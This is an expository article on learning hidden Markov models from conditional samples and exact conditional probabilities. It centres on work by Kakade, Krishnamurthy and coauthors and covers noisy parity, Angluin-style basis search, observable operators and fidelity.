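# Learning hidden Markov models from conditional samples: the work of Akshay Krishnamurthy and coauthors

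## Hidden Markov models and why they are hard to learn from random samples

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a probability model for sequences in which an unseen state moves at random and emits one visible symbol at each step. Engineers have long used HMMs for speech recognition, and biologists for analysing genomes. A few tables of numbers specify the model, and a computer can use them to quickly calculate the probability of any sequence. Learning a good model from observed sequences is much harder. Most theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can do it in the worst case from random sequences alone.

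In *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) asked whether the difficulty goes away when the learner can choose how a sequence begins and then see random continuations of it, and found that it largely does. If the learner can ask for exact conditional probabilities, their algorithm efficiently learns every HMM. If it gets only random continuations, their second algorithm is efficient for HMMs that score well on a measure they call fidelity, which include the standard hard examples. They left the remaining HMMs as an open problem, which Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra solved in 2024.

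Sham Kakade, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Gaurav Mahajan and Cyril Zhang posted the paper in February 2023, presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory that July and revised it in February 2024. The conference's online proceedings list Mahajan first, so the paper is also cited as Mahajan, Kakade and colleagues (2023).

### The model and the goal

An HMM with $S$ hidden states and $O$ visible symbols has three ingredients. The initial distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The transition matrix $M$ has as its entry $M[s',s]$ the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The emission matrix $E$ has as its entry $E[o,s]$ the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $o$. To get the probability of a sequence of length $T$, add up over every path the hidden state could have taken:

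$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_T]=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T}\mu(s_1)\,E[x_1,s_1]\prod_{t=2}^{T}M[s_t,s_{t-1}]\,E[x_t,s_t].$$

The sum has $S^T$ terms, but we can compute it with about $TS^2$ multiplications by keeping $S$ numbers, one per state, and updating them at each symbol. Each update multiplies the vector of these numbers by a matrix that depends only on the symbol, $A_o = M\,\mathrm{diag}(E[o,\cdot])$, so the probability equals $\mathbf{1}^\top A_{x_T}\cdots A_{x_1}\mu$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones.

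Learning, in this line of work, means finding a distribution $\widehat{\Pr}$ close to the true one in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all sequences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\Pr,\widehat{\Pr})=\tfrac12\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\bigl|\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_T]-\widehat{\Pr}[x_1,\dots,x_T]\bigr|.$$

A distance of 0.05 means that the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most five percentage points. The learner receives a target error $\varepsilon$ and an allowed probability of failure $\delta$. There are about $10^{30}$ binary sequences of length 100, too many to list in a table, so the learner has to return a compact representation that can be used to compute the probability of any given sequence.

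This is a more modest aim than recovering $\mu$, $M$ and $E$, because a learner that only has to match the distribution doesn't need to determine which HMM produced it. Renaming the hidden states or adding a dummy one changes the HMM but not its output distribution. Even with a fixed number of states and ignoring renaming, some HMMs have the same output distribution as a different HMM, and then no amount of data can distinguish the two. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, found that deciding whether a given HMM has such a counterpart can itself be computationally hard.

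### Rank

The theorems that follow use only one property of HMMs, their rank. Splitting a sequence after $t$ symbols gives a history $h$ and a future $f$. For each $t$, the conditional probabilities $\Pr[f|h]$ form a matrix with a column for each history of length $t$ and a row for each future of length up to $T-t$. The rank $r$ of the distribution is the largest rank among these matrices.

For an HMM the rank is at most $S$, by an argument that Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) wrote out in their revised version. Once the current hidden state is known, the history carries no further information about the future. Therefore

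$$\Pr[f|h]=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Pr[f\,|\,s_{t+1}=s]\;\Pr[s_{t+1}=s\,|\,h].$$

Read as a statement about matrices, this is a product of one matrix with $S$ columns and another with $S$ rows, and such a product cannot have rank above $S$. (A history of probability zero has no conditional distribution of its own. The authors supply one by treating all states as equally likely after it, which keeps the bound intact.)

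There are $O^t$ histories of length $t$, but the distributions over their futures all lie in a space of at most $S$ dimensions, where $S$ is the number of states. The rank $r$ can be far smaller than $S$. An algorithm is efficient if its running time and number of queries grow at most polynomially in $T$, $O$, $r$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

### What random samples allow

When the learner sees only complete sequences that the HMM generated independently, the standard approach is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It needs little data, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in general. Practitioners use the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the parameters to that estimate. The result depends heavily on the starting parameters, and the algorithm can settle on a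 poor solution that no small change improves.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, found a way round the guessing for a large class of HMMs. Their method needs only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples at the start of each sequence. Let $P_{2,1}$ be the table of probabilities for the first two symbols, and $P_{3,x,1}$ the table for the first and third when the second is $x$. A singular value decomposition of $P_{2,1}$, a standard way of finding the main directions of a matrix, yields a matrix $U$ whose $S$ columns span the same space as the columns of $E$. The learner then computes, for each symbol $x$,

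$$B_x=(U^\top P_{3,x,1})(U^\top P_{2,1})^{+},$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse. Everything on the right comes from observed frequencies. Yet $B_x$ equals $(U^\top E)A_x(U^\top E)^{-1}$, the matrix from the probability formula seen in different coordinates. In a product $B_{x_T}\cdots B_{x_1}$ the changes of coordinates cancel between neighbours, and with suitable vectors at the two ends (also computed from the frequencies) the product gives the probability of the whole sequence. The learner never finds out what the hidden states are.

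The result depends on a rank condition, which requires every state to have positive initial probability and $M$ and $E$ to have full column rank. The condition on $E$ fails if one state's output distribution is a mixture of those of other states, because the learner could then confuse that state with the mixture. It always fails when there are more states than symbols. Hsu and colleagues point out that treating several consecutive symbols as one can sometimes fix this, and they considered the HMMs behind the hardness results unlike those found in practice. They may well be right about speech, but many natural HMMs have more states than symbols, and for some of these, grouping symbols into short blocks doesn't help.

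### Noisy parity

The standard example of such an HMM is noisy parity. The first $T-1$ symbols are independent fair coin flips. The last symbol is the parity of a secret subset $I$ of them (1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise), flipped with a fixed probability $\alpha < 1/2$. For example, an instance could have 20 input bits, so $T=21$, and $\alpha=0.1$.

To write this as an HMM, let the hidden state record the bit about to appear, the parity of the earlier bits that belong to $I$, and the position in the sequence. This gives $2 \times 2 \times T = 4T$ states, or 84 here. At each step, the model emits the state's bit, updates the parity with it if the position belongs to $I$, and draws a fresh random bit for the next position. The last bit instead equals the running parity with probability $1-\alpha$. With only two symbols, the emission matrix has rank 2, far below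 the 84 needed for full rank.

The distribution also has rank at most two. Two histories of the same length whose bits in $I$ have the same parity give the same distribution over futures, so for each $t$ the matrix of $\Pr[f|h]$ has at most two distinct columns. Noisy parity is therefore hard for some reason other than high rank.

Triples of symbols reveal nothing about $I$ here. The first three symbols are three independent coin flips, and choosing other positions does not help. If the chosen positions leave out even one bit of $I$, the final bit looks like a fair coin flip, independent of the other chosen bits. When the secret subset has ten bits, statistics on ten or fewer positions therefore carry no information about it. The learner has to look at eleven positions at once without knowing which eleven.

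The obstacle is computation, not lack of data. With 20 input bits, there are $2^{20}$ subsets, or about a million. The parity computed from the right subset agrees with the last bit in about 90 percent of random sequences, while the parity from any wrong subset agrees in about 50 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent samples falls far from its mean, 240 random sequences are enough to pick out the right subset with over 99 percent confidence. A laptop can check a million subsets. With 200 input bits, the data needed grows only about tenfold, but there are about $10^{60}$ subsets, far too many to check.

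Without noise, Gaussian elimination would quickly recover $I$, because each sequence gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown membership of $I$. But elimination adds equations together, so their errors accumulate. If each equation is right with probability 0.9, its correlation with the truth (the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong) is 0.8, and a sum of $k$ equations has correlation $0.8^k$. For 100 equations, that is about two in ten billion. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman from 2003, which *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) takes as its starting point, collects an enormous pool of equations and searches it for small groups that add up to a single unknown. For $n$ input bits, it needs $2^{\Theta(n/\log n)}$ time and samples, which is better than trying every subset but still far from polynomial.

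An efficient learner for all HMMs would do better than that. Suppose it returned a model of the noisy parity distribution with total variation error 0.05. For each setting of the input bits, we can guess the true parity by taking the final bit that the model makes more probable. With $\alpha=0.1$, this guess can be wrong for at most an eighth of the inputs, since each wrong guess adds to the model's error. To test whether position $i$ belongs to $I$, we can draw random inputs and compare the guesses before and after flipping bit $i$. The two guesses differ at least three quarters of the time if $i$ is in $I$, and at most a quarter of the time if it is not. Repeating this test a few times for each position therefore recovers $I$ with high probability. So if noisy parity is hard, learning HMMs from random samples is hard too.

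### Whether the assumption still stands

Noisy parity is believed to be hard mostly because decades of attempts to solve it efficiently have failed. Cryptographers design systems that rely on its hardness, and *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes it as widely conjectured to be hard even at noise rates as low as about $1/\sqrt n$. There is little theoretical support for this belief. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), only one known method proves that random instances are hard if some worst-case problem is, and it covers only noise rates so close to one half that each label is almost a coin flip, so it does not apply at a flip rate of 0.1. The worst-case problem it starts from is also uncomfortably close to a version that can be solved in polynomial time.

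*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how several other famous hardness assumptions were refuted within a few weeks in October 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions on $n$ variables, needs time exponential in $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that one of the company's internal Claude models discovered.

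None of this shows that noisy parity is easy to learn. The bound for 3-SAT is subexponential, and noisy parity has had a subexponential algorithm since 2003 without anyone giving up the assumption that it is hard. The argument about HMMs requires that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and as of late 2026 none is known. Still, anyone who trusted the assumption because clever people had long tried and failed to refute it has reason to be somewhat less confident than a year earlier.

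### Letting the learner choose the history

Kakade and colleagues kept the hard distributions but gave the learner access to one of two oracles. An exact probability oracle takes a history $h$ and a future $f$ that together make up a full sequence, and returns $\Pr[f|h]$ exactly. A learner with this oracle may also draw ordinary random sequences. A conditional sampling oracle takes only a history and returns a random future, drawn afresh from $\Pr[f|h]$ each time. Given an empty history, it returns an ordinary random sequence, so the learner can still do everything it could with random samples. The conditional sampling oracle is also more realistic, because a person who completes a prompt acts roughly like one.

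Noisy parity collapses at once under conditional sampling. Ask for the future of the 20-bit history that has a single 1 at position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. Its parity on the secret subset is 1 if $i$ belongs to $I$ and 0 if it does not. The only symbol left to come is the last one, and it reports that parity correctly nine times in ten. Repeat the query $m$ times and take a majority vote. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong or tied vote by

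$$e^{-2m(1/2-\alpha)^2}=e^{-0.32\,m}.$$

For $m=24$ this is about 0.00046. Over all 20 positions, the chance of any mistake is then below 0.0093, so 480 queries find the whole subset with probability above 99 percent. This bound is loose, since the exact binomial probability of failure is below 2 in 100,000. The same 480 answers also give an estimate of how often the last bit is flipped, typically accurate to within one or two percentage points. If the subset is correct, the error in that estimate equals the total variation distance between the learned distribution and the true one.

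By the same calculation, 200 input bits require 31 queries per position, or 6,200 in total, whereas searching through the subsets would mean considering $10^{60}$ candidates. Queries help because the learner can choose an input that isolates one unknown, which a random sequence of 200 bits would almost never do, and can repeat the same query until the noise averages out. Dana Angluin's 1987 $L^*$ algorithm had already shown how much chosen queries can help in learning deterministic finite automata, which have no randomness.

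But this trick requires knowing in advance that the distribution is a noisy parity. With that knowledge, the learner can identify the 20 histories to query and be sure that a single future symbol is informative enough. In an arbitrary HMM, the informative histories could be any of exponentially many, and two of them might differ only in the joint distribution of many future symbols, where any particular sequence is too rare to see twice. Can a learner that knows only that the rank is small still find the right histories to query?

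## Learning from exact conditional probabilities

An algorithm can learn a hidden Markov model efficiently if the oracle returns exact conditional probabilities. The table of these probabilities has exponentially many entries, but its low rank lets the algorithm represent it compactly. The algorithm finds the few entries it needs for this with a search method that Angluin invented for finite automata.

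### Storing the table in small matrices

Let $F_t$ be the set of all futures, of length up to $T-t$, that can follow a history of length $t$. A basis $B_t$ is a set of histories of length $t$ whose future distributions combine linearly to give that of every history of the same length. Every such history $h$ then has a vector of coefficients $\beta(h)$, with an entry $\beta_b(h)$ for each basis history $b$. For every future $f$ in $F_t$,

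$$\Pr[f|h]=\sum_{b\in B_t}\beta_b(h)\,\Pr[f|b].$$

The full table has rank at most $r$, so a basis of at most $r$ histories exists at every length. The matrix $\Pr[F_t|B_t]$ has entries $\Pr[f|b]$, and its product with $\beta(h)$ is the table's column for $h$, written $\Pr[F_t|h]$. The coefficients in $\beta(h)$ may be negative.

This doesn't yet save any space, since there are $O^t$ histories and each has its own coefficients. But the tables for neighbouring lengths overlap. For a basis history $b$, a next symbol $o$ and a future $f$ after that,

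$$\Pr[of|b]=\Pr[o|b]\,\Pr[f|bo].$$

The left side is an entry of the table for length $t$, in column $b$. On the right, $\Pr[f|bo]$ is an entry of the table for length $t+1$, where column $bo$ is a combination of the columns in $B_{t+1}$ with coefficients $\beta(bo)$. So let $A_{o,t}$ be the matrix that has, for each $b$ in $B_t$, the column $\Pr[o|b]\,\beta(bo)$. Then

$$\Pr[oF_{t+1}|B_t]=\Pr[F_{t+1}|B_{t+1}]\,A_{o,t},$$

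where $oF_{t+1}$ means the futures that begin with $o$. The matrix $A_{o,t}$ is an operator. To see what it does, multiply both sides by $\beta(h)$. The left side becomes $\Pr[oF_{t+1}|h]$, which is $\Pr[o|h]$ times $\Pr[F_{t+1}|ho]$, so

$$\beta(ho)=\frac{A_{o,t}\,\beta(h)}{\Pr[o|h]}$$

gives valid coefficients for the longer history. An operator updates the coefficients when a symbol arrives, much as the matrices $A_o$ of an HMM update the weights on its hidden states.

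To get the probability of a whole sequence, start from the empty history, the only member of $B_0$, and apply one operator per symbol. At the far end, let $B_T$ contain any single complete sequence, whose only future is the empty one, with probability 1. Then

$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_T]=A_{x_T,T-1}\cdots A_{x_2,1}\,A_{x_1,0}.$$

The leftmost factor is a row and the rightmost is a column, so the product is a number. There are $OT$ operators, each of size at most $r\times r$. For noisy parity with 20 input bits, the operators together have at most 168 entries, which describe a distribution over about two million sequences.

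Kakade and colleagues take this representation from Jaeger's *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (2000). Jaeger wrote an HMM as a product of matrices and then allowed negative entries, which enlarges the class of models. His example is a "probability clock" that emits the symbols $a$ and $b$. Every $b$ resets it, and every $a$ rotates a three-dimensional internal vector by one radian, so during a run of $a$'s the probability of another one rises and falls about every six steps. Because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, no HMM with finitely many states can reproduce the process. If sequences have a fixed length, some HMM can always reproduce their distribution, but it may need far more states than the rank. An algorithm whose running time depends on the rank can therefore handle distributions that would be impractical to write as HMMs.

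Jaeger also proposed learning the operators from one long sequence by counting how often certain groups of futures follow certain groups of histories, then inverting a small matrix of counts. The user has to choose the groups, and the quality of the estimates varied considerably with the choice. Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem because their rank condition guarantees that histories of a single symbol suffice. In general, the learner has to search for a basis among exponentially many histories.

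### Angluin's algorithm for finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string, moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm learns such a machine from two kinds of query, defined in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner picks a string and asks whether the target automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and a teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string on which the proposed and target automata disagree.

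The learner keeps a table of histories against endings, where each entry records whether the target automaton accepts the history followed by the ending. Two histories with different rows must lead to different states. The learner treats each distinct row as a state, builds an automaton from these states and proposes it to the teacher. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner has merged two histories that some ending distinguishes, and adding strings from the counterexample to the table reveals a new state. The learner can never find more states than the target automaton has, so the process eventually ends.

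Kakade and colleagues adapt the idea behind $L^*$ to low-rank distributions. Their learner receives probabilities instead of accept or reject answers. It looks for histories that are linearly independent of those it already has, whereas $L^*$ looks only for different ones. The learner has no teacher to answer equivalence queries, so it tests its model on random sequences.

### The algorithm

For each length $t$, the learner keeps a set of histories $B_t$ and an equally large set of test futures $\Lambda_t$, chosen so that the matrix $\Pr[\Lambda_t|B_t]$ is invertible. At the start, $B_t$ contains only the string of $t$ zeros, and $\Lambda_t$ contains a single symbol that has positive probability after it. (At the two ends, $B_0$ and $\Lambda_T$ contain only the empty string.) The learner then repeats these steps:

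1. Query the oracle for the entries of $\Pr[\Lambda_{t+1}|B_{t+1}]$ and $\Pr[o\Lambda_{t+1}|B_t]$. Put these two matrices into the operator equation, in place of the ones that cover all futures, and solve it for the estimated operators $\widehat A_{o,t}$.
2. Draw $n$ random sequences. For every prefix $x_1,\dots,x_t$ of each one, compute the prediction $\Pr[\Lambda_t|B_t]\,\widehat A_{x_t,t-1}\cdots\widehat A_{x_1,0}$ and compare it with the true probabilities $\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_t,\Lambda_t]$.
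3. If every prediction is exactly right, stop and return the operators.
4. Otherwise, take a prefix with a wrong prediction and find a place along it where the predictions turn from right to wrong. Suppose they are right after $\tau$ symbols and wrong after $\tau+1$. Add $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ to $B_\tau$. Add to $\Lambda_\tau$ the symbol $x_{\tau+1}$ followed by a test future on which the prediction failed. Then return to step 1.

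The oracle requires futures that complete a sequence, but many test futures are too short. Two queries are enough to compute the probability of a shorter future $f$, because $\Pr[f|h]=\Pr[fg|h]/\Pr[g|hf]$ for any $g$ that completes the sequence and has positive probability after $hf$.

### A three-bit example

One example is noisy parity with $T=3$, both input bits in the secret subset, and a flip probability of 0.1. The four sequences whose last bit gives the correct parity have probability 0.225 each, and the other four have probability 0.025 each.

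The learner starts with the histories 0 and 00, each with the test future 0, so every operator is a single number. For a first symbol 1, the equation is $\Pr[0|0]\,\widehat A_{1,0}=\Pr[10]$, or $0.5\,\widehat A_{1,0}=0.25$, so $\widehat A_{1,0}=0.5$. For a second symbol 1, it is $\Pr[0|00]\,\widehat A_{1,1}=\Pr[10|0]$, or $0.9\,\widehat A_{1,1}=0.05$, so $\widehat A_{1,1}=1/18$.

Now suppose a random sequence begins with 11. The model predicts that 110 has probability $0.9\times\tfrac1{18}\times 0.5=0.025$, and the true value is 0.225. With only one history of length one, the model assumes that a first symbol 1 has the same consequences as a first symbol 0. One symbol earlier the prediction was still right, at 0.25 for the sequence beginning 10. So the learner adds the history 1 and the test future 10, and the matrix at length one becomes

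$$\Pr[\Lambda_1|B_1]=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.05&0.45\end{pmatrix},$$

with columns for the histories 0 and 1. Its rank is two.

After solving again, the learner predicts 110 correctly, but it gives the sequence 011 a probability of $0.1\times\tfrac1{18}\times0.5\approx0.0028$, when the true value is again 0.225. The only history of length two is still 00, so the model has to treat 01 as a scaled copy of it. A final 0 is a ninth as likely after 01 as after 00, and the model wrongly applies the same ratio to a final 1. The sequence 101 fails in the same way. Together, 011 and 101 make up 45 percent of random sequences, so a few samples will almost surely include one of them. The learner adds the history 01 and the test future 1 from 011.

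The operators are now exact:

$$\widehat A_{0,0}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \widehat A_{1,0}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \widehat A_{0,1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \widehat A_{1,1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\widehat A_{0,2}=(0.9\;\;0.1),\qquad \widehat A_{1,2}=(0.1\;\;0.9).$$

For 011 they give $0.9\times0.5\times0.5=0.225$, which is the correct probability. Apart from the factor of one half for each coin flip, the two coefficients stay the same if the second symbol is 0 and swap if it is 1. The learner therefore tracks the running parity, although nothing in the algorithm refers to parity.

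### Why each addition raises the rank

Let $h$ be the history that step 4 adds and $o$ the symbol after it. Write $B$ and $\Lambda$ for the sets at length $\tau$ before the addition. Let $v$ be the product of the learned operators along $h$, divided by $\Pr[h]$. The prediction at $h$ was right, so

$$\Pr[\Lambda|h]=\Pr[\Lambda|B]\,v.$$

One symbol later it was wrong. The wrong prediction was $\Pr[\Lambda_{\tau+1}|B_{\tau+1}]\,\widehat A_{o,\tau}\,v$, which equals $\Pr[o\Lambda_{\tau+1}|B]\,v$, because that is the equation the learner solved to get $\widehat A_{o,\tau}$. So for the new test future $f$, which starts with $o$,

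$$\Pr[f|h]\neq\Pr[f|B]\,v.$$

Suppose that the new row of the enlarged matrix, the one for $f$, were a combination of the old rows, with weights $w$. This would have to hold in the old columns and in the new one, so $\Pr[f|B]=w^\top\Pr[\Lambda|B]$ and $\Pr[f|h]=w^\top\Pr[\Lambda|h]$. But then

$$\Pr[f|h]=w^\top\Pr[\Lambda|h]=w^\top\Pr[\Lambda|B]\,v=\Pr[f|B]\,v,$$

a contradiction. The new row is independent of the old ones, so the rank rises by one and the enlarged matrix is again invertible.

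No matrix can exceed rank $r$, so there can be at most $rT$ additions. The limit drops to $(r-1)(T-1)$ because the matrices for lengths 1 to $T-1$ each start at rank one, and those for lengths 0 and $T$ never change. In the three-bit example the limit is two, and the learner needed both additions.

### The guarantee

Kakade and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for a distribution of any rank $r$ over binary sequences, the algorithm is efficient and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, outputs a distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution. The result holds without any condition on the transition or emission matrix, so it covers every HMM with two symbols.

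The limit on additions ensures that the algorithm stops, but not that its final model is good. If the model is wrong on more than a fraction $\eta$ of random prefixes of some length, the chance that $n$ fresh samples all miss the error is at most $(1-\eta)^n\le e^{-\eta n}$. A model that passes the test is therefore very probably exact on all but a small fraction of prefixes. It may still be badly wrong on the rest, and can even assign them negative probabilities, so the authors convert it into a proper distribution, one symbol at a time. They compute the model's conditional probability for one of the two symbols, move it to the nearest value between 0 and 1 if it falls outside that range, and give the remainder to the other symbol. The errors accumulate only polynomially over the sequence, and taking $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon/T^2$ is enough.

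Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality here and gets a total of order $rT^5\log(Tr/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples and queries. The bound $e^{-\eta n}$ is tighter for a test that allows no errors, and it reduces the number of random sequences to order $rT^3\log(Tr/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

The authors chose binary symbols for simplicity, which loses little generality. A learner can write each of $O$ symbols as a block of about $\log_2 O$ bits and run the binary algorithm on the result. Histories that end partway through a block add at most $r$ to the rank for each way the block can begin, so the rank grows by at most a factor of about $O$.

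### Earlier work on weighted automata

Much of this was possible before 2023. A weighted automaton, also called a multiplicity automaton, assigns a number to every string by multiplying one matrix per symbol between a fixed row vector and a fixed column vector. Its Hankel matrix has the number assigned to the string $uv$ in row $u$ and column $v$. In *Learning Weighted Automata*, Balle and Mohri recount Fliess's theorem that the rank of this matrix equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that assigns the same numbers.

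They also describe a generalisation of $L^*$ in which a membership query returns the value of a string. As in Algorithm 1, each counterexample raises the rank of a small block of the Hankel matrix. To learn an automaton with $n$ states, the method needs about $n$ equivalence queries and on the order of $On^2L$ membership queries, where $L$ is the length of the longest counterexample. A better way of processing counterexamples reduces the factor $L$ to $\log L$. In *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata*, Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues gave a simple algorithm of this kind and used it to learn several classes of logical formulas.

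This method nearly gives Theorem 1. The function that equals $\Pr[x]$ on sequences of length $T$ and zero on all other strings has a Hankel matrix that splits into one block for each history length. Each block has rank at most $r$, so an automaton with at most $r(T+1)$ states computes the function. The exact probability oracle can answer every membership query. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) points out that random sampling can replace equivalence queries if a probably approximately correct model is enough.

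Kakade and colleagues add the last step, which turns a function that is right on most random sequences into a proper distribution close in total variation. They describe the theorem as a warm-up for their main result. That seems fair, though their 2024 revision cites Angluin and Jaeger but not the work on weighted automata.

The later paper *An $L^*$ Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) treats an easier special case, automata in which each symbol leads to a single next state. The learner can then merge histories whose rows are proportional and never needs linear combinations. This case includes noisy parity but not most HMMs, because different histories in an HMM can produce infinitely many distributions over the hidden state.

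### Why the probabilities must be exact

Algorithm 1 chooses its next step by testing whether two numbers are equal, and in the rank argument a mismatch of any size proves that there is a new independent direction. Random samples cannot confirm that two numbers are equal, since an estimate of the probability 0.225 from 10,000 sequences has a standard error of about 0.004, and even a perfect prediction would usually look like a counterexample. The limit on additions would also fail, because a low-rank matrix plus random noise generally has full rank, as Balle and Mohri note. A learner working from estimates could therefore keep finding "new" directions long after it had found all the real ones. Even rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic could cause this.

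A small tolerance would be enough in the three-bit example, where the differences are large, but it fails for longer sequences. In noisy parity with 20 input bits, if the first bit belongs to the secret subset, the histories 0 and 1 differ only in the probabilities of complete futures, which are 20 symbols long and each have a probability below two in a million. Each of these futures is nine times as likely after one history as after the other, and a learner with the exact oracle can find this out in two queries. A learner with samples would typically need more than half a million draws to see a particular future even once, and about $10^{60}$ with 200 input bits.

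## Learning from conditional samples

With a conditional sampling oracle, the learner has to estimate the operator equation from random futures. Solving the equation can turn small errors in its entries into large errors in the operators. The model then multiplies $T$ operators together, so their errors can grow with every symbol. Kakade and colleagues address the first problem by weighting the futures and the second by measuring the error in a new way.

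### Why the equation is unstable

From here on, let $F_t$ contain only the futures of length exactly $T-t$. Write $C_t$ for the matrix $\Pr[F_t|B_t]$, and $C_t^{(o)}$ for its rows that belong to futures beginning with $o$. In this notation, the operator equation is

$$C_{t+1}\,A_{o,t}=C_t^{(o)}.$$

If the smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix on the left is $\sigma$, an error of Euclidean length $u$ on the right can change the solution by as much as $u/\sigma$.

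For noisy parity, take a basis of two histories with opposite parities on the secret subset. Every future has probability $(1-\alpha)/2^{T-t-1}$ after one of them and $\alpha/2^{T-t-1}$ after the other. The smaller singular value of this two-column matrix is

$$\frac{1-2\alpha}{2^{(T-t-1)/2}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the singular value is 0.025 at $T=21$ and $t=10$, but about $7\times10^{-16}$ at $T=201$ and $t=100$. Frequencies counted from $m$ random futures have a Euclidean error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so the learner needs about 1,600 futures to bring the error down to the singular value when $T=21$, and about $2\times10^{30}$ when $T=201$.

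The two columns are easy to tell apart, because each future is nine times as likely after one of the two histories as after the other. But each column's probabilities sum to 1 over so many futures that every entry is tiny, and sampling noise does not shrink with the entries.

### Weighting the futures

The remedy is to divide by how common each future is. Let $d_t(f)$ be the average of $\Pr[f|b]$ over the basis histories $b$, and let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix of these averages. Multiplying both sides of the operator equation by $C_{t+1}^\top D_{t+1}^{-1}$ gives

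$$\Sigma_{t+1}A_{o,t}=C_{t+1}^\top D_{t+1}^{-1}C_t^{(o)},\qquad \Sigma_t=C_t^\top D_t^{-1}C_t.$$

Numerical analysts call this preconditioning. The equation loses no information, because $\Sigma_t$ and $C_t$ send exactly the same vectors to zero. (A future with $d_t(f)=0$ is impossible after every history, so the learner can leave it out.) The system also becomes small: for a basis of $n$ histories, $\Sigma_t$ is an $n\times n$ matrix, with entries

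$$\Sigma_t[i,j]=\sum_{f}d_t(f)\,\frac{\Pr[f|b_i]}{d_t(f)}\,\frac{\Pr[f|b_j]}{d_t(f)}.$$

The ratios in this sum lie between 0 and $n$ however rare the future is. For noisy parity with $\alpha=0.1$, each ratio is 1.8 for half of the futures and 0.2 for the other half. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_t$ are therefore $(1.8^2+0.2^2)/2=1.64$ and the off-diagonal entries are $1.8\times0.2=0.36$. For every sequence length, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.28, or $2$ and $2(1-2\alpha)^2$ in general. (The paper gives half of these values, an error that does not affect its conclusions.) Without the weights, the smaller eigenvalue of the corresponding $2\times2$ matrix would be about $5\times10^{-31}$ in the longer example.

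### Estimating the weighted matrix

To estimate $\Sigma_t$, the learner uses the fact that each entry is also an average over random futures:

$$\Sigma_t[i,j]=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\Pr[\cdot|b_j]}\left[\frac{\Pr[f|b_i]}{d_t(f)}\right].$$

It asks the oracle for random futures after $b_j$. For each one, it then needs the probability of that future after $b_i$ and after every other basis history. Counting how often the future comes up would take far too long, so the learner builds the probability from next-symbol probabilities:

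$$\Pr[f|b]=\prod_{\tau}\Pr[f_\tau\,|\,b\,f_1\cdots f_{\tau-1}].$$

Each factor requires its own queries. The learner submits the history $b$ followed by the first $\tau-1$ symbols of $f$, and records how often the next symbol is $f_\tau$. Most of the algorithm's queries start with one basis history and continue with part of a future that the oracle generated after a different one. In ordinary random samples of long sequences, any particular combination would almost never appear, let alone often enough to estimate a probability.

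These estimates must have small relative errors. If the learner overestimated each of 100 factors by one percent, the product would be 2.7 times too large. If all the factors are at least $\theta$, the learner needs on the order of $T^2/(\gamma\theta)^2$ queries per factor, up to a logarithm, to estimate the product with a relative error of $\gamma$. When a factor appears to be smaller than $\theta$, the learner sets the probability of the whole future after $b$ to zero. This is harmless if $\theta$ is small enough, because futures that contain such an improbable step have a total probability of at most about $OT\theta$ after $b$.

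### Fidelity

Weighting does not rescue every distribution. Kakade and colleagues introduced fidelity to describe when it does. A distribution has fidelity $\Delta^*$ if there are bases $B_t$, each with at most $1/\Delta^*$ histories, such that for every $t$

$$\sigma_+\bigl(R_t^\top R_t\bigr)\ge\Delta^*,\qquad R_t[f,h]=\Pr[f|h]\,\sqrt{\frac{\Pr[h]}{d_t(f)}}.$$

The matrix $R_t$ has a row for every future and a column for every history of length $t$. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $\sigma_+$. The averages $d_t(f)$ come from $B_t$.

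Each randomly drawn history gives a vector, which is the distribution over its futures with each entry divided by $\sqrt{d_t(f)}$. These vectors span a space of dimension at most $r$. The eigenvalue is their mean squared component along the weakest direction in that space. It is small if that direction matters only after rare histories or barely changes the probabilities of futures. Because a basis needs as many histories as the rank, fidelity can never exceed $1/r$. The bases in the definition have to exist, but the learner doesn't have to know them.

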